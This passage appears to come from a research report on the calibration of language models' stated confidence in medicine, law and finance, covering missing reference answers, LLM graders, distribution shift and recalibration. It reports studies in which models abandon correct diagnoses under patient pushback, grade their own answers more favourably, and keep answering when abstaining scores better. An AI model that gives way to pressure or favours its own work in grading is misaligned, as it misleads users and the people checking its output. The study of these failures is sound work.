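Whoever uses the forecast must also choose the probability at which to act on it. *CredWise* (2026), a credit system built around a conventional statistical model, predicts default once the probability reaches 23%. That threshold would suit a lender that loses about 3.3 times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan, but not one that loses 20 times as much as it earns.

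Leaving this choice to a language model would be risky. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models on general science and mathematics questions and found that their stated confidence did not fall when the penalty for wrong answers rose. This was correct, since a larger penalty does not make an answer less likely to be right. But the models also failed to abstain when the penalty was large enough that abstaining would have scored better on average. A lender or fund should therefore set the threshold in its own software and use the model only for the probability.

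## What if there is no agreed right answer to check against?

Measuring calibration requires knowing which answers are right. Exam questions come with an answer key, and anyone can look up a figure in a company filing. But many of the questions professionals ask in their work have no reference answer, for one of four reasons.

| Why the reference answer is missing | Example | What a tester can still observe |
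| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts disagree | Is the skin lesion in this photograph malignant? | How many experts gave each answer |
| The question is legally open | Does an old statute cover a new kind of product? | What competent lawyers argue |
| The outcome arrives late or never | Will this borrower repay over five years? | Who has defaulted so far |
| The outcome appears only for some cases | Would a refused applicant have repaid? | Whether approved applicants repaid |

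### Experts who disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether a chatbot's reply met a given standard. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them.

Medical uncertainty does not seem to explain much of the physicians' disagreement. They disagreed 13.4% of the time when the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions that were neither medically uncertain nor unclear. When a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, they disagreed 28.0% of the time. More complete questions would therefore probably remove some of the disagreement, but not most of it, since these categories explain only about 3% of the variation. The physicians were grading replies, so disagreement about diagnoses could follow a different pattern.

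When experts disagree about the right answer, both their own scores and an AI system's are harder to interpret. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) grouped skin cases by how well a panel of dermatologists agreed. In one set of cases, dermatologists included the reference diagnosis among their top three 92% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 62% when its members all disagreed. The AI system's figures were 82% and 63%. The AI matched the dermatologists on the cases where the panel members all disagreed, but this means little when the reference diagnosis is in doubt. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), an expert may score no better than a random labeler if the reference answers are uncertain enough.

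### Questions the law leaves open

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the rule "no vehicles in the park" to show that a law may not settle every case. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) recounts, the rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank that serves as a war memorial. Hart thought judges had to use discretion in such cases. Ronald Dworkin replied that even hard cases have a right answer in principle (*Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) summarizes the debate). The disagreement hardly matters for testing a model's stated confidence, because even if Dworkin is right, testers have no way to look up the right answer.

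*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) describes a test in which three models, all now old, answered 500 legal questions 20 times each. The same model sometimes named opposite winners on the same question. A legal expert reviewed pairs of these opposing answers and found no unsound analysis. If a model stated 80% confidence in each answer, the two figures would total 160%, so at least one would have to be wrong even though both arguments are respectable.

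When a model's answers change under repeated sampling, the instability seems to come mostly from quirks of that model. If it came mainly from questions being open, different models would be unstable on the same questions, but the correlations between models were low. Repeated sampling therefore probably can't reliably detect open questions.

A single answer can hide the fact that a question has no agreed right answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. The model gave an unqualified yes to some prompts and the opposite answer to others.

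When there is no agreed right answer, a tester can sometimes ask a related question that can be checked later. For example, instead of asking whether a tenant is right, the tester can ask whether the appeals court will rule for the tenant, which usually has an answer eventually. But the ruling also depends on the judges and on how well each side argues, so this tests forecasting more than legal analysis.

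### Outcomes that come late or never

Even a forecast of a ruling may never be scored. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* points out that legal outcomes can depend on settlements, appeals and procedural decisions. If a case settles, there is no ruling to compare with the forecast, and an appeal can reverse a result after a tester has used it to score the model. If clear cases settle more often, the cases that reach judgment are harder than average, and a model scored only on those will look more overconfident than it is.

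When outcomes arrive late, a model can look better than it is. Suppose a model gives each borrower a 90% chance of repaying a five-year loan, but 4 of every 100 original borrowers default each year, so only 80% repay in full. After two years, 92% are still paying, and the model looks slightly underconfident. The lender sees the full ten-point overconfidence only after five years, and by then it has probably replaced the model.

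### Outcomes that only some cases reveal

Suppose a lender's model gives 600 of 1,000 applicants a 95% chance of repaying and the other 400 a 60% chance. The lender approves only the 600, and 570 of them (95%) repay. The model looks perfectly calibrated, but its 60% estimate is untested because the other 400 never received loans.

| True repayment rate of the 400 refused | How many would have repaid | ECE over all 1,000 applicants |
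| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 120 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 240 | 0 |
| 85% | 340 | 0.10 |

The lender's records look the same in all three cases. In the last one, it has turned away 340 people who would have repaid.

Researchers use the term "selective labels problem" for cases where an outcome is known only if an earlier decision allowed it to be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites evidence that tests on approved applicants misstate how accurate and fair a credit model is for applicants in general. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists a medical example, diagnostic testing, where a result exists only if somebody ordered the test.

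Sometimes the missing outcome exists somewhere else. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that are hidden from outcomes that never occur. If a refused applicant borrows from another bank, a credit bureau may have the repayment record, but if nobody lends to the applicant, there is no record.

Lenders often use "reject inference" to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved (*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021)). This usually assumes that they resemble approved applicants with similar files, which is itself in doubt. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail here. They propose filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently make the same decision.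 This may help to train a model, but it is a weak way to test one because it assumes the experts were right.

The most direct solution is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. If the lender approves 40 of the 400 and 34 repay, the true repayment rate is almost certainly above 60%. But if the 60% was accurate, about 16 of the 40 loans will default, and the lender has to absorb those losses to get the information.

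When professionals check the doubtful answers and use the confident ones as they stand, they collect plenty of evidence about answers marked 60% and almost none about answers marked 98%. The second group matters more because nobody catches its errors. A firm can get the missing evidence by also checking a random sample of the answers it would otherwise accept unchecked.

### One number for a long answer

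A legal memo or a discharge summary makes many claims, so a tester has to decide what "right" means before scoring the model's confidence. If an answer makes 20 independent claims, each 98% likely to be right, the chances multiply, and all 20 will be right only about 67% of the time.

Confidence in each claim doesn't determine confidence in the whole answer. A model could correctly report 98% for each claim and 67% for the whole answer being free of errors. If the errors tend to occur together, for example because many claims rely on one bad source, the figure for the whole answer could be as high as 98%.

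A confidence score for each claim is more useful to someone checking the answer, because it shows which claims most need checking. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write short biographies and texts about science and geography, with about 25 claims in each answer, and compared the claims with Wikipedia. In the biographies, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 72% of its claims right but only 46% of its sentences, since a sentence often contains several claims.

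The leading methods sampled ten more answers to the same prompt and measured how well these supported each claim. Stated confidence did worse than these methods. The best method for each model and subject had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80. Calibration was weaker, with expected calibration error rarely below 0.1.

Removing the less certain half of Gemini's claims raised the share that were right from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this removed about 23 wrong ones and 27 right ones. That is an improvement for a biography, but a doctor who needs 98% would still have to check all the remaining claims.

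Bouchard and colleagues also tried using the lowest claim score as the confidence in the whole answer. This predicted the share of correct claims less well than the average score did. But the lowest score might be a better guide to the chance that an answer has no errors, which is what matters to someone who needs every claim to be correct.

### The largest test of long answers

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compares four sources of confidence. The study collected 685,000 responses by up to 20 open models to science and mathematics questions. Average response length ranged from about 290 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,400 on graduate-level science.

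| Source of confidence | How it works | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | The model rates its answer afterwards | Mostly a few high values, with little relation to accuracy |
| True-or-false judgment | The model's token probability for calling its own answer true | Close to 100% for many models, whether right or wrong |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Multiplies a confidence score for every token | Close to zero for long answers |
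| Answer consistency | The share of ten responses that reach the same final answer | Well calibrated across models and subjects |

Claim-conditioned probability has the same problem with length as ordinary token probability. Stated confidence was slightly better for some models that reason before answering, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss models on hard questions.

This is strong evidence for answer consistency on questions with one short final answer. But Müller and colleagues scored only that answer, not the claims leading up to it. A legal memo with the right conclusion and a misquoted case would pass such a test. Müller and colleagues also warn that consistency fails as a check when a model keeps making the same mistake, as happened in Wang's test on financial filings.

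The testers chose questions with a definite answer so that grading errors would not be mixed up with errors in the models' confidence. For questions without an answer key, testers need something else to check the answers against.

### Scoring against the spread of opinion

Suppose seven of ten dermatologists call a lesion benign and the other three call it malignant. If testers use the majority vote as the reference answer, a model that is 100% confident in "benign" gets a perfect score. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) argues that the majority answer is not a meaningful target in such cases and that testers should compare the model with the whole spread of opinion. The model would then score best with 70% confidence in "benign".

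A calibration test can give opposite results depending on whether it compares the model's confidence with the majority answer or with the spread of opinion. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a simple artificial example in which opinion on one group of cases split 70 to 30. A standard correction fitted to the majority answers cut the expected calibration error against those answers from 3.25% to 1.11%. But it raised the error against the spread of opinion from 6.26% to 9.64%, because it made the model more confident on the contested cases.

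Fixing this doesn't have to take a large panel. Tao and colleagues found that one expert opinion per case worked as well as the full spread of opinions for fitting a correction, since individual differences average out over many cases. A hospital could therefore keep the individual votes it already has instead of reducing them to a majority. However, one vote per case can't show how experts would split on a particular patient. Tao and colleagues also simulated the disagreement in the medical part of their evidence.

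The main weakness of this approach is that the share of experts who believe something can differ from the chance that it is true. In 1980 most doctors would have blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but a bacterium turned out to cause many of them. A model that matched the spread of opinion would have scored well and been wrong. A biopsy or a later outcome that can settle the question is a better reference than any vote. If experts disagree because the question leaves out a key fact, adding the fact is better than teaching a model to reproduce the disagreement.

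### Panels and typical professionals

A panel can combine several opinions into one label by voting or discussion. Voting works best when the experts make unrelated mistakes. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three learned the same outdated rule, the majority may be no more accurate than a single doctor.

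Even a panel that is right 90% of the time can't confirm that a model's 98% confidence is justified. If their errors are unrelated, a model that is right 98% of the time would agree with the panel on only about 88% of cases. The model would look overconfident by about ten points, even though the panel's errors caused most of the disagreements.

Panel labels can also hide how close the vote was. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians graded answers from five models to 3,800 questions. Two physicians graded most answers, and another voted if there was no majority. That extra vote decided 2,537 of 18,000 labels (about one in seven). A simple accuracy score counts these labels the same as unanimous ones. Philipp and colleagues left out the 2% of answers that still had no majority. Excluding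 so few does little harm, but a test that drops many contested cases becomes too easy.

Another option is to test whether a model does as well as a typical professional. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three classes of heart risk. Their agreement with an adjudicated standard ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians' pooled score was 0.52, and five of eleven models matched or exceeded it.

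When clinicians vary this much, matching their average is a fairly undemanding test. Accepting it as sufficient also assumes that the model's errors do no more harm than a person's, but here several models placed patients two classes away from the standard and no clinician did. The comparison still helps decide when a model should defer to a person, because it estimates the human error rate, which lowers the confidence needed to skip a check. However, it does not test whether the model's own confidence is accurate.

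### Language models as graders

Human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model to judge which answers are right. This can work quite well. In Philipp and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' consensus 88% of the time, about as often as a single physician agreed with the others.

The models used as graders rarely abstained from judging an answer. A typical physician abstained on about 3% of the easiest questions and 14% of the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash never did. Four of the five models that graded their own answers rated them 8 to 16 points more favorably than models from other families did.

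Graders can do much worse on less structured tasks. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* reports how often pairs of graders preferred the same note, where chance agreement would be 50%. Two physicians agreed 62% to 74% of the time. An older model, Qwen 2.5 72B, agreed with physicians only 46% to 58% of the time.

The most serious problem arises when the grader and the model being tested make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 95% confidence, and 80 are right, so it is overconfident by 15 points. Two graders are each right about 85 of the 100 answers.

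| | Grader that shares the model's mistakes | Grader with unrelated mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers marked right | 80 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong answers marked right | 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Measured accuracy | 95% | 71% |
| Apparent overconfidence | None | 24 points |

Two graders can be equally accurate overall, yet one can make a model look perfectly calibrated while the other makes it look far worse calibrated than it is. A grader's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to show whether it can test calibration.

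Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used strong models' own answers as the key for grading other models. Each grader overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated stronger models because it marked right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. This is especially concerning for the newest models, since there may be no stronger model to grade them. Giving the grader a trusted reference answer should help, but the questions in this section often have none.

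Grading errors also distort measures of discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, had people and automated graders judge the same answers to trivia questions. With human grades, the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had an AUROC of 0.92, the best of seven methods. The average fell to 0.81 with the better automated graders and to 0.70 with mediocre ones. For another small model, the method that was worst under human grades rose from 0.67 to about 0.96 with poor graders, placing it near the top.

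Grading errors can hurt good methods the most, because a score that separates right from wrong answers almost perfectly can hardly gain from them. Some published comparisons may therefore have been unfair to stated confidence, though its poor results on medical exams don't have this problem, since exams have an answer key. Grading errors can also make a method look better than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of unusual wording, which can lower a model's confidence and also lead a grader to mark a right answer wrong, so that the low confidence looks justified.

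The remedy is to have people grade a sample and repeat the confidence test with their grades. Ilia and Aziz found that a fairly small sample was enough to tell good automated graders from bad ones in their settings. But of the 61 papers they found using automated graders, only 14 had checked the graders against people.

### Facts and values

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Suppose a drug lowers a patient's chance of a stroke from 5% to 3% and raises the chance of a serious bleed from 1% to 2%. Two patients who agree on these probabilities can still make different choices, because the drug is worth taking for someone who considers a stroke and a bleed equally bad, but not for someone who considers a bleed three times as bad.

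There is also no single right answer when a decision depends on a person's attitude to risk. A client with a 70% chance of winning \$100,000 may reasonably accept a settlement of \$60,000, even though going to court is worth \$70,000 on average before costs, and another client might reasonably refuse the same offer.

A tester can check the 3% and the 70% against enough outcomes. But "90% confident that you should take the drug" has no reference answer unless the question specifies whose priorities count. Experts' urgency ratings may mix judgments about facts with judgments about priorities. In *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how urgently patients need care, physicians' ratings were at least two levels apart in 180 of 217 ambiguous cases. Some physicians may have read the facts differently, and others may just have been more cautious.

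A model's consistency can hide disagreement among experts. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared the decisions of models and physicians on clinical cases that involved conflicting values. The physicians' typical level of disagreement was equivalent to a split of about 72 to 28 between two options, but each model nearly always repeated the same decision. How much a model's decisions varied was almost unrelated to how much physicians disagreed (average correlation −0.005). Confidence estimated by repeated sampling would therefore be nearly 100% for a choice that more than a quarter of the physicians rejected.

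Stated confidence may reflect disagreement somewhat better. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of grading students' work, Claude Haiku's average confidence was 91% when human graders agreed and 83% when they split. Gemini Lite's fell only from 99% to 98%. Nobody seems to have shown a similar drop for medical or legal choices.

Scoring against the spread of opinion would at least penalize a model for presenting a contested choice as certain. But a patient whose priorities match those of the minority of physicians needs accurate probabilities for the stroke and the bleed, not a recommendation with 28% confidence. The patient can then decide how much each outcome matters.

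## Why can confidence that passed a test fail in use?

Suppose a hospital has good reference answers and finds that when its model states 90% confidence, it is right 90% of the time. That result applies to the model, cases, prompt and software used in the test, and any of these can change afterwards. The best-known change is distribution shift, where the cases the model handles in use differ from those in the test.

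### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose 10% of patients at a test hospital have a certain disease. Before a patient is examined, the odds of disease are 1 to 9. The model correctly gives one patient a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, so that patient's symptoms and test results have multiplied the odds by 9.

Now a patient with the same findings comes to a clinic where only 1% of patients have the disease. The starting odds are 1 to 99, and the findings again multiply them by 9:

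$$\frac{1}{99}\times 9=\frac{1}{11}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\text{probability}=\frac{1}{1+11}\approx 8\%$$

A model that still states 50% is now too high by 42 points. If $\pi$ is the share of patients with the disease, the general rule is

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

Every patient's odds change by the same factor, so the patients stay in the same order and a hospital that checks only AUROC would not notice the change. For example, *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid cancer model (not a language model) that kept an AUROC near 0.90 at a new site, although the outcome occurred only 61 times for every 100 the model predicted. A chat model might adjust its confidence if the prompt said where the patient came from, but someone would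 have to test that.

The same arithmetic applies in finance. If the share of loans that default rises from 2% to 6% in a recession, a risk of default that was correctly put at 10% becomes 26%. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose software sends a customer's message to a person whenever the model is less than 90% confident about what it concerns. One message in ten is a complaint, until a service outage raises the share to four in ten and so multiplies the odds of a complaint by six. Among messages that the model marks "not a complaint, 90%", the share that are in fact complaints then rises from 10% to 40%, but the software still doesn't send them to a person because the stated confidence hasn't changed.

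The rule assumes that only the frequencies change, but often other things change too. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* describes a fall-prediction model that was moved to a service where falls were less than half as common. Under the rule, the model should have overstated the risk there, but it understated it.

In law, the right answer can change. If a legislature cuts the deadline for a type of claim from three years to two, every claim between two and three years old goes from in time to late. A model that states 95% confidence that such claims are in time goes from nearly always right to always wrong. Reweighting old test cases can't fix this because, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains, it works only if the same case still has the same answer and the old test covered every kind of case that now occurs.

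Modest shifts may do less damage than these examples suggest. Iqbal and colleagues simulated 2,000 changes in the mix of each of five public data sets and compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for fixed options, with a conventional classifier. On average, Jev's calibration error grew by at most one point more than the classifier's. A much bigger problem was Jev's error on hate speech, which was already 0.28 before any shift.

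Stated confidence becomes less reliable when questions are harder or less familiar than those in the test. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked two models to state their confidence before answering trivia questions in English, trivia questions translated into Marathi (a language of western India), and questions about local matters in that region.

| | English trivia, ECE | Translated trivia, ECE | Local questions, ECE | Local questions, AUROC |
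| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 | 0.56 |

Translation did fairly little harm, but on local questions, stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A county court's practices and a small pension scheme's rules are also local knowledge, so a good score on national law or federal regulation may be weak evidence that stated confidence is reliable there. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found the same failure, with an AUROC of about 0.5, when biomedical questions became much harder.

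### A good average with a bad group inside it

Calibration errors in different groups of patients can cancel. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for each of 1,000 diagnoses. It is right for 92% of the 950 patients with typical symptoms and 52% of the 50 patients with unusual ones. That makes 900 of the 1,000 diagnoses right, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, yet the patients with unusual symptoms account for 24 of the 100 errors. If a referral center where half the patients have unusual symptoms adopts the model because of this ECE, the model's 90% answers will be right only 72% of the time.

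Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* that deferral can fail even when average calibration looks excellent. They tested conventional classifiers, not chat models, on predicting 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays. The main model, MedFuse, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 2% and an AUROC of 0.739. Removing the cases it was most uncertain about should have raised the AUROC for the remaining cases, but the average AUROC across different amounts of deferral fell to 0.705.

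Deferral did worst on the rarer conditions, which Lechuga López and colleagues attribute to miscalibration. This is plausible, but their measure can't establish it because, for each condition, they calculated calibration error only among the patients who turned out to have it. As in the test on economics papers, this can make even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated, especially on rare conditions.

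Part of the fall in AUROC may also come from which patients are deferred. When almost every patient's risk is below 50%, the patients closest to 50% count as the most uncertain but are also those at highest risk. Deferral then removes many of the sick patients whom the model ranked correctly and leaves the ones it missed. A hospital might welcome this, since a doctor would see the riskiest patients. The study is still good evidence that a low average ECE does not guarantee useful deferral. When the researchers gave rare conditions more weight in training, the AUROC after deferral rose to 0.764 even though the average ECE more than doubled. A hospital would learn more from the error rate among accepted answers for each condition.

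For language models, there is some evidence of a similar weakness on rare diseases. In simulated consultations, *MoBayes* (2026) found that a language model working alone abstained more often on rare diseases than on common ones, which is the right direction. It was still less accurate on the rare cases it chose to diagnose, so it did not abstain enough. (The paper proposes a rival system, which gives its authors a reason to want the language model to look bad.)

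### Moving the number without new evidence

Even when the cases stay the same, the conversation around them can change. The mildest change is rewording the request. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence score in two equivalent ways on 100 questions, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88. This is only partly reassuring, because correlation doesn't detect a uniform shift in scores. If the second wording lowered every score by ten points, the correlation would be perfect, but a firm that accepts only answers scored 98% or higher would accept none.

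Token probability also depends on the prompt's wording. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the probability that five small open models assigned to the same answers after different prompts. The average probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt reversed which was better calibrated, token probability or stated confidence.

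User pressure has much larger effects. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) had nine models diagnose 1,391 written cases and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A simulated patient then replied three times without adding any symptom or test result. When the patient only asked neutral follow-up questions, seven of the nine models abandoned at most 11% of the leading diagnoses they had rated 5. When the patient voiced mild doubt without suggesting an alternative, MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, abandoned 27% of them and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 94%.

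The two commercial models in the study did better than most, but when the patient insisted on a wrong but plausible diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 still changed its leading diagnosis in 30% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 42%. Both switched more often to a third diagnosis than to the patient's. Each lost about 12 points of accuracy on the exam-based cases. A rating of 5 was somewhat informative, since the models gave up diagnoses rated 4 or lower even more often, but they rated almost every leading diagnosis 4 or 5.

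Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, which probably matters a good deal. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) pushed wrong answers on eight current models for three turns and measured changes in their answers, not in their confidence. With reasoning off, the models ended up accepting the wrong answer on 1.3% of easily checked facts but on 30% of hard logic puzzles. Most of the concessions on puzzles came where the models couldn't find the answer themselves. They gave way in 36% of those conversations, compared with 4% where they could reliably find it. With reasoning at maximum, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all the puzzles and never gave way on any of them.

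So it is hard to get a model to change an answer it can check. An insistent user probably won't change its answer about a drug's standard dose. Diagnosing from incomplete facts or predicting the outcome of a lawsuit is more like the hard puzzles, and more reasoning may not help if there is nothing to check the answer against. A tester can easily measure the effect of pushback by replying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to each answer and asking for the confidence again.

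Long conversations without pressure seem to matter less, at least for recent models. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested three models by having them elaborate on their own answers over five turns. Average confidence fell by 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and changed by less than 1 point for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It barely changed on factual questions. This is weak evidence because the study covers only 15 questions per model.

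Older and smaller models drift more in their stated confidence, and not all in the same direction. In Tran (2026), *Not One Belief*, the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-7B fell as the conversation went on even when its accuracy stayed flat, while the probability it assigned to its answer tokens often rose. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) found that stated confidence can rise after a hint that contains no information. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), requiring models to give a confidence score with each answer made them easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set.

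### Low confidence and an answer anyway

A model can accurately state 60% confidence and still answer a question it should have declined. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats inaccurate confidence and failure to decline as separate faults, because the first concerns what the model reports and the second what it does. Correcting the stated confidence would not change whether the model answers.

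*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, the January 2026 study, found a large gap between models' stated confidence and their decisions to answer. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost up to 100, and declining earned nothing. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence stayed the same, and they went on answering almost everything, even at the highest penalty, where the earlier rule sets a threshold of 99% confidence. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

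The researchers then applied the threshold to the confidence each model had stated. On a set of extremely hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of GPT-5 nano from −0.69 to almost zero and that of Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models had not used. But even with the threshold, all ten models scored lower than a program that never answers, which would have scored zero. No threshold can make up for calibration as poor as that of Gemini 3 Flash, which stated 89% confidence on average with an ECE of 0.50.

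Other evidence suggests that models can act on their confidence if the instructions are simpler. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four older models factual questions and told them to abstain when their confidence was below a stated percentage. Both the percentage and the models' confidence clearly affected how often they abstained. The researchers also directly changed the internal signal for confidence in the open model Gemma 3. Abstention fell from 67% at the lowest setting to 7% at the highest, so the signal helps cause the decision.

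Kumaran and colleagues told the model the threshold, while the other study stated only a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. That may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, though the models and questions also differed. The effect also depended on the model and the prompt's wording. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o failed on Gemma 3, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find a good one.

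*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, April 2026) offers a partial remedy that adds three things to the prompt: a request for a confidence score, the points for each outcome, and a few principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. GPT-5 mini went from answering about 97% of obscure factual questions to 56%, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%.

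That is a real improvement, but with those points answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70%. A model with accurate confidence that followed this rule would have been wrong on less than 30% of its answers. For GPT-5 mini, ignoring the model's own decisions about when to answer and keeping the same number of answers with the highest stated confidence worked slightly better, with 32% wrong. I-CALM did better than this selection by confidence on the two other models in the main comparison. A hospital or law firm that can set a confidence threshold in software should probably do so, and use prompts like these where it has only a chat window.

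### When the product changes

A provider can change a hosted model without its users doing anything, and the effect on the model's confidence is hard to predict. Across the three versions of Claude Opus in the general calibration test described earlier, calibration got slightly worse and then much better.

A small change to a model can improve its calibration on one task and worsen it on another. Iqbal and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-9B with Nimble-9B, which is the same model plus an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights. Nimble was better calibrated at sorting customers' requests, but worse calibrated and much less accurate at judging the tone of financial news. A vendor that tested only customer requests could truthfully report an improvement, even though the model had become worse for a fund that uses it to read financial news.

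Not every update harms calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model to agree with its users and found that ECE rose by only 0.006, which could easily be due to chance. Since nobody can tell beforehand whether an update will do harm, the practical answer is to keep a set of scored local cases and rerun them after each update.

Adding search or other tools changes the product more than most updates do. Tran gave small open models a retrieved sentence after they had answered a trivia question. When the sentence contained the right answer, the models corrected 67% to 76% of their persistent errors. When it did not, they corrected few errors and, in the worst case, changed 70% of their right answers to wrong ones. Larger models are probably less fragile, but their accuracy also depends on what the search finds. A confidence test of a legal tool therefore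 covers its database as well as its model, and a new database requires a new test even if the model is the same.

### What recalibration on local cases can repair

Recalibration fits a correction to cases with known answers, as Platt scaling did for medical images. Fitting it on local cases works best when the confidence scores still rank the answers usefully but are too high or too low overall. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Li and Yang in which recalibrating on about 50 scored local cases recovered most of the lost calibration. The falls model underestimated risk at one new site and overestimated it at another, and local recalibration corrected both errors.

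If only the prevalence has changed and a hospital knows the local prevalence, it can use the odds formula without any other fitting. The correction can be large. *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* describes models built on a sample where one person in five had low blood sodium, for use in a population where about one in 900 did. The formula converts a 50% risk in the sample to about 0.4% in the population.

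Software can also estimate the new mix from the model's own outputs, without scored cases. Iqbal and colleagues found that this lowered Jev's error by 2 to 3 points on the two data sets where its calibration was worst, but recalibrating with scored cases lowered it far more.

| What went wrong | What local recalibration can do | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The condition is rarer or more common | Move every probability to the right level | Someone has to notice when the rate changes again |
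| One group does worse | Fix that group, if fitted to it separately | Rare groups supply few scored cases |
| The questions are much harder or unfamiliar | Lower the average confidence to match accuracy | Right and wrong answers still get similar scores |
| The law or the market has changed | Nothing, until cases under the new conditions exist | The old cases teach the wrong answer |
| A user pushes back | Little, if the scored cases are single questions | The number still moves without new evidence |
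| The model answers despite low confidence | Correct the number | The model still answers, unless software applies the threshold |

The case in the third row is the most serious for deferral. Accurate recalibration then gives nearly every answer about the same confidence, as with the medical images, so a person still has to check them all. Conformal prediction has these problems too, because its standard guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the scored ones.

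Recalibration can slightly reduce accuracy. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a signal for whether a model had watched enough of a video to answer a question about it. On a new set of videos, the old threshold gave 14% accuracy and a threshold chosen for that set gave 87%. But where the share of positive cases hadn't changed, using the same scored cases to make a new correction lowered accuracy slightly. To tell whether recalibration is likely to help, a hospital needs to know its local share of positive cases, and it may have to score a sample of its own patients to find out.

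## How much testing would justify trusting a stated confidence?

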